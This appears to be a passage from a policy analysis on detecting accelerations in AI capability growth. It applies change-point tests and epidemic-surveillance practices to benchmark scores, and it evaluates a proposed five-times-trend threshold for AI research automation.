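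Experiments inside AI companies could give better evidence than another analysis of past trends, as Ho and Whitfill conclude. A company could, for example, halve the compute budgets of randomly chosen research teams and measure how much their progress slows. A small slowdown would suggest that labour can replace compute. The result would be most useful if some of the teams worked on large training runs, since the disagreement is mainly about those.

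## What could a monitor of AI growth borrow from epidemic surveillance?

A monitor of AI growth could borrow the tests statisticians use to spot a sudden change in a series, along with much of the record-keeping of epidemic surveillance. It would need only a trend line whose slope can change and enough model releases to estimate that slope, so it would not have to assume that capability spreads like an infection. Releases are scarce, so a reliable alarm would usually come late.

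### A trend with a slope that can change

The simplest suitable model has three parts:

score = level + noise

new level = old level + slope × time since the last release

new slope = old slope + small drift + occasional jump

Suppose the level is 160 ECI points and the slope is 15 points a year. The model predicts 162.5 for a release two months later. If that release scores 168.5, it is 6 points above the prediction, or two standard deviations if the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. The analyst would attribute part of the gap to noise and raise the estimated level and slope a little to account for the rest. Allowing more drift makes the estimated slope respond faster but also fluctuate more. A larger daily step in EpiFilter has the same effect on the estimated reproduction number.

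The model has no generation interval or reproduction number, because it does not assume that past gains cause later ones. It can therefore show that growth has sped up but not why.

### Adding up small surprises

When the slope doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, the first few scores look ordinary. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from many scores that would each be unconvincing alone. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe the procedure, which for AI scores would work as follows:

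1. Subtract the old trend from the new score.
2. Divide the probability of the remainder under the new trend by its probability under the old one, and take the logarithm.
3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, b.

The total stays near zero while scores fit the old trend and tends to rise after a change. In one simulation by Xie and colleagues, the average of a noisy series rose by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see by eye. The test detected the change 60 observations later with b = 2, but would have raised a false alarm at observation 112 with b = 1.

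A change in slope needs a small modification, because the gap between the old and new trends keeps widening. The analyst keeps a separate total for each possible break date and watches the largest. If the new trend is m points above the old one when a model appears, and the model scores r points above the old trend, the amount to add is

m × (r − m/2) / σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With one release a month, the gap grows by 1.25 points each time. If every score fell exactly on the new trend, the total would be 2.6 after four releases, 4.8 after five and 7.9 after six.

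In theory, a threshold of b guarantees an average of at least e^b releases between false alarms. With b = 3, that average is at least 20 releases, or 20 months, and the alarm in this example would come at the fifth release. Raising b to 5 increases the average to at least 148 releases, or about 12 years, and delays the alarm by only one release. However, the calculation assumes that the analyst knows the old trend, the new slope and the size of the noise. Real scores would also scatter around the new trend, which could easily move the alarm by a month or more.

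According to *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (2015), testing the gains between successive releases instead of the scores themselves can make a change in slope almost invisible. In the example, the average monthly gain rises by only 1.25 points, while the noise in the difference between two scores is 4.2 points. The sixth release, however, scores 7.5 points above the old trend.

### Keeping a probability for every break date

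Bayesian online change-point detection gives a probability instead of a yes-or-no alarm. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track the run length, which is the number of observations since the last break. An analyst starts with a probability for each possible run length and updates them all when a new score arrives:

1. For each run length, predict the new score from only the scores since that supposed break.
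2. Multiply the probability of each run length by the probability it gave to the actual score.
3. Move a fraction 1/λ of each result to a run length of zero, in case a break has just happened, and lengthen the other runs by one.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and refit the trend for each run.

The setting λ is the average number of observations the analyst expects between breaks. A smaller λ gives earlier alarms but more false ones. With a constant λ, the probability of a break at the latest observation is always 1/λ, whatever the score, so evidence for a break there can come only from later releases.

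The table uses the same monthly scores as the CUSUM example and, for simplicity, compares one possible break date with no break at all.

| Releases since the break | Probability of a break if λ = 60 (one every five years) | Probability of a break if λ = 12 (one a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 4 | 19% | 55% |
| 5 | 67% | 92% |
| 6 | 98% | Over 99% |

After four releases, two analysts with the same data could reasonably disagree about whether growth has sped up if one expects breaks more often than the other. The ECI record has only one or two suspected breaks, too few to estimate λ well. The full method would also take longer to detect a break than the table suggests, because it has to estimate a separate slope for each run from very few scores.

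### How many releases does it take?

Both examples assumed that the new trend starts where the old one ended. If capability may also have jumped once, as some analysts suspect it did when reasoning models arrived, the analyst has to estimate the slope from the new releases alone. Its standard error is

σ / √Σ(t_i − t̄)²

where t_i is the date of each release in years and t̄ is their average. The table assumes noise of 3 points, evenly spaced releases, a known break date and a known old slope of 15. The last column gives the chance of detecting a rise to 30 with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time.

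| Releases since the break | Standard error of the new slope | 95% range around a slope of 30 | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 over three months | 17 | −3 to 63 | 22% |
| 6 over six months | 7.2 | 16 to 44 | 67% |
| 12 over a year | 2.8 | 25 to 35 | Over 99% |

After three months, the data are compatible with anything from a halt in growth to a fourfold speed-up. After six months, a monitor still has a one-in-three chance of missing a doubling of the growth rate.

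Waiting longer improves precision much more than extra releases do. Matching the six-month precision after three months would take about 32 model releases instead of three. Ruling out a jump also lowers the three standard errors, to about 11, 4.0 and 1.5, but the analyst would need a good reason to do so.

These figures are much less optimistic than the delay of two to three months Ho and colleagues found in their simulations. Their example settings have about 600 models over ten years, or 15 every three months, and noise of a little over one ECI point. With those numbers, the standard error after three months would be about 4 instead of 17. Most of the difference therefore comes from the number of usable models and the noise in their scores.

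Epidemiologists get a new count every day. Suppose an outbreak has about 100 reported cases a day, with random variation of 10%, and its doubling time shortens from 14 days to seven. After one week of counts, the change in the growth rate is 2.6 times its standard error. The AI example takes six months to reach 2.1 times. A new AI score every day for three months, with the same noise, would still leave a standard error of 4.3 points a year. Daily counts help, but the outbreak is easier to judge mainly because a week of growth is large compared with the noise.

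*Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (Fang and Siegmund, 2020) applies a sequential test for slope changes to daily COVID-19 counts, with thresholds set to give a 5% or 1% chance of a false alarm within a year. South Korea reported its first case on 20 January 2020, and the test raised an alarm on 21 February, dating the change to six days earlier. For Italy, the test raised an alarm on 26 February, about two weeks before the national lockdown, and dated the change to about five days before the alarm. These were retrospective tests on very steep increases, so they show what daily data allow in favourable conditions.

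The date of a slope change can be uncertain even when the change is obvious. In one simulation by Fang and Siegmund, the slope changed halfway through 100 observations, and the 95% confidence region for the date was about 30 observations wide. With one AI release a month, 30 observations would span two and a half years. An analyst can reduce this uncertainty by fixing the date from outside evidence, such as the launch of a new training method. A bend in the scores is not outside evidence, since a test at a date chosen that way would use the same data twice.

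### What is an alarm worth?

The detector that Ho and colleagues simulated had a 38% false-positive rate. If it caught 90% of real accelerations, and growth sped up in 20 of every 100 periods, it would raise 18 true alarms and about 30 false ones, so only 37% of its alarms would be true.

The absence of an alarm would be more informative. The detector would raise no alarm in about 52 periods, and growth would have sped up in only two of them. An alarm therefore raises the probability of an acceleration from 20% to 37%, while no alarm lowers it to about 4%.

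The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which ranged from 14% to 54% in the simulations. With the other assumptions unchanged, 62% of alarms are true at the lowest rate and 29% at the highest. The assumed 20% prior probability of an acceleration matters as much. An analyst who already put that probability at 50%, perhaps because of evidence from inside a company, should raise it to 70% after an alarm.

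A stricter test would make alarms more reliable but would miss more accelerations in the first months. With a known break date, a 5% false-positive rate and three releases, about 53% of alarms would be true. But the test would miss most real accelerations, so an official who heard "no significant change" after three months would lower their estimate of the probability of an acceleration only from 20% to 17%.

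### Which surveillance practices transfer?

Several epidemic surveillance practices don't depend on how infections spread, so a monitor of AI growth could use them too. For each one, the table lists an AI data source and data that the public lacks.

| Practice | Epidemic example | Public AI source | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early indicators alongside late ones | Positive tests before deaths | Tests of AI research skill, alongside the ECI and time horizons | How researchers divide their time |
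| Estimates of what is missing | Nowcasts of unreported cases | Release dates and occasional company statements about internal models | A full record of when staff first used each model |
| A dated log of interventions | Lockdown dates | Company announcements, new laws, and notes on changed tests | When each company adopted a new training method |
| Archived estimates | Forecasts stored before the outcome | METR's task data and the published code behind the ECI method | The full data behind Anthropic's AECI |
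| Scenarios | Projections with and without a new variant | Published trends and outside estimates of computing power | Companies' research plans and budgets |

An early indicator would ideally change before capability scores do. *TasteVal* (2026) measures research taste, roughly how efficiently an AI model chooses experiments compared with human experts. Its main score doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months afterwards (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Fixing the date of this change at 11 December narrows the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months. But the change came about two months after Anthropic's reported speed-up began, so there is no evidence yet that research taste gives earlier warning than capability scores.

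Changes inside companies might show up sooner. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power, how many researchers they employ, and what share of research spending goes on capital instead of labour. They think outsiders could estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources. Companies would have to supply most of the rest, and Chan and colleagues suggest that they report it confidentially to governments, which could possibly publish industry totals. These reports could cover the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

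Using several indicators also shortens the wait. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the best possible average delay for a change to a new fixed level as roughly

log γ / I

where γ is the average number of observations before a false alarm and I is the information in each observation. Two equally informative and independent indicators would double I and halve the delay. For a change in slope, however, the evidence grows with the cube of the time since the break, so doubling the information shortens the wait by only about a fifth. The gain would be smaller still for the ECI and the time horizons of Kinniment and colleagues, because the two are not independent.

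Even a rough register of when models were first used internally would help analysts estimate what is missing, because they could plot models by the date they existed. Without a register, analysts can at least report a range, for example by assuming a delay of two months and then one of six.

The log of interventions should include new laws and shelved models, and also changes to the measurements, such as METR's new tasks in January 2026.

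Archived estimates matter because later data can change old scores. Suppose an analyst estimates a slope of 30 points per year from six releases over six months, and a revision then lowers the newest score by 3 points, which reduces the slope to about 26. Someone who sees only the revised series cannot tell whether an alarm based on the first estimate was reasonable. Nguyen and Fithian reproduced METR's time-horizon chart from public data, so outsiders can check at least one version. A proper archive would also keep each earlier version, with the data and code used at the time.

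Analysts could use scenarios to state their assumptions about growth instead of hiding them in one forecast. Starting from a score of 174, the best model would reach 189 after a year at the old pace, 204 at the doubled pace and 234 if the pace immediately doubled again. Analysts could add assumptions about computing power or regulation to each scenario and later check whether they held.

### A threshold at five times the trend

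Epidemic agencies often tie actions to a measured quantity, and AI companies have begun to do the same. In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, proposed a common threshold for AI research automation: a model causes progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the ECI. For each company, they divide the rise in score between two record-setting models by the time between their releases:

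rate = (new score − earlier score) / (new date − earlier date)

The two models must be at least three months apart, and the company crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times its baseline. The baseline comes from a fixed period, either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. If analysts kept updating it, a steady acceleration would raise the baseline too, and the ratio might never reach five.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's safety framework, which describes a generation of progress taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling of the pace. Anterola and colleagues reconcile the two by counting extra progress. A year at double speed adds 12 months of progress at the old rate, and so do three months at five times the speed. Google DeepMind's framework uses the phrase "substantially accelerating" without giving a number.

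They tested the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 in April 2026 on Anthropic's version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 on its release 134 days earlier. The increase works out to about 44 points a year, which is 2.7 times the baseline of 16 and below the threshold.

The rule would raise few false alarms. To trigger it at the baseline used, a company would have to gain about 20 points in three months, as much as the public ECI record gained in the year to November 2026. With noise of 3 points in each score, a company growing at twice its baseline would trigger the rule by chance in about one comparison in 500.

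But the exact ratio is unreliable, because it uses only four scores. The same noise gives the Mythos rate a standard error of 12 points a year and the baseline rate a standard error of 4. Lowering the baseline by one standard error, from 16 to 12, would lower the required rate from 82 points a year to 60. Fitting lines through all of a company's models would make better use of the data, and Anterola and colleagues recommend this for the baseline.

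A larger problem is that the rule would miss a lasting doubling of speed. Two years at double speed would produce 24 extra months of progress, twice as much as three months at five times the speed, but the ratio would stay near two. The METR range that Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic's current speed-up lies entirely below five, yet Cotra thinks the company has already crossed its own threshold. The two standards are equivalent only at their minimum durations.

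A threshold based on total extra progress would cover both cases. For example, it could be triggered when the best model is 12 months ahead of the fixed baseline trend. Progress at double the baseline speed would reach that point after a year, and progress at five times the speed would reach it after three months. This rule resembles a CUSUM test and likewise depends on the estimate of the old trend. If the baseline slope is wrong by 4 points a year, the baseline's error grows by that amount every year, so the rule would need a large margin or regular review.

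Companies could also delay a release to stay below the proposed threshold. A gain of 20.5 points over three months just meets it, but holding the model for one more month lowers the ratio to 3.8. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model first became available internally, and they suggest outside audits where companies do not publish that date. They also acknowledge that the measure is backward-looking, since a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help. The measure does not identify why progress sped up either, though they argue that faster progress may justify more safety measures whatever the cause.

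### Acting early or waiting

Whether to act on an uncertain alarm depends on how harmful it would be to ignore a true alarm or respond to a false one. If 37% of alarms are true, acting is worthwhile when it would prevent more than about 1.7 times as much harm in a true case as it would cause in a false one. An extra round of safety tests could easily meet that condition. So could a request to see the scores of unreleased models, which would also help show whether the alarm is real. Stopping a large training run costs far more, so a decision-maker could reasonably want stronger evidence first.

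Waiting is risky too, because an official who insists on near-certainty would be responding to considerably more capable models than the ones that caused the concern. Suppose the pace of growth doubles and an official waits from the third month after the change until the twelfth, when the standard error has fallen from 17 to 2.8. The best model will have gained another 22.5 points in the meantime, instead of 11 at the old pace. Health officials have an even stronger reason to act early, because in the outbreak that doubles every week, three weeks of waiting would mean eight times as many infections.

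Frequent false alarms can make people stop responding. With the numbers above, a monitor would raise about five false alarms for every three true ones. Officials could limit the harm from false alarms by agreeing in advance on a small first response and on what evidence would justify expanding or ending it. For example, an alarm from the ECI might trigger extra tests, while restrictions on training would require six months of scores and a separate indicator that also shows an acceleration. If the indicators were independent and equally reliable, a second alarm would raise the probability of an acceleration from 37% to 58%. The true figure would be lower because real AI indicators overlap.

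If a company slows its research after an alarm, later scores may fall back towards the old trend and make the alarm look false. A dated record of the forecast and of what the company did next would help analysts tell a successful response from a mistaken alarm. As with lockdowns, they would still have to estimate what would have happened without the slowdown.
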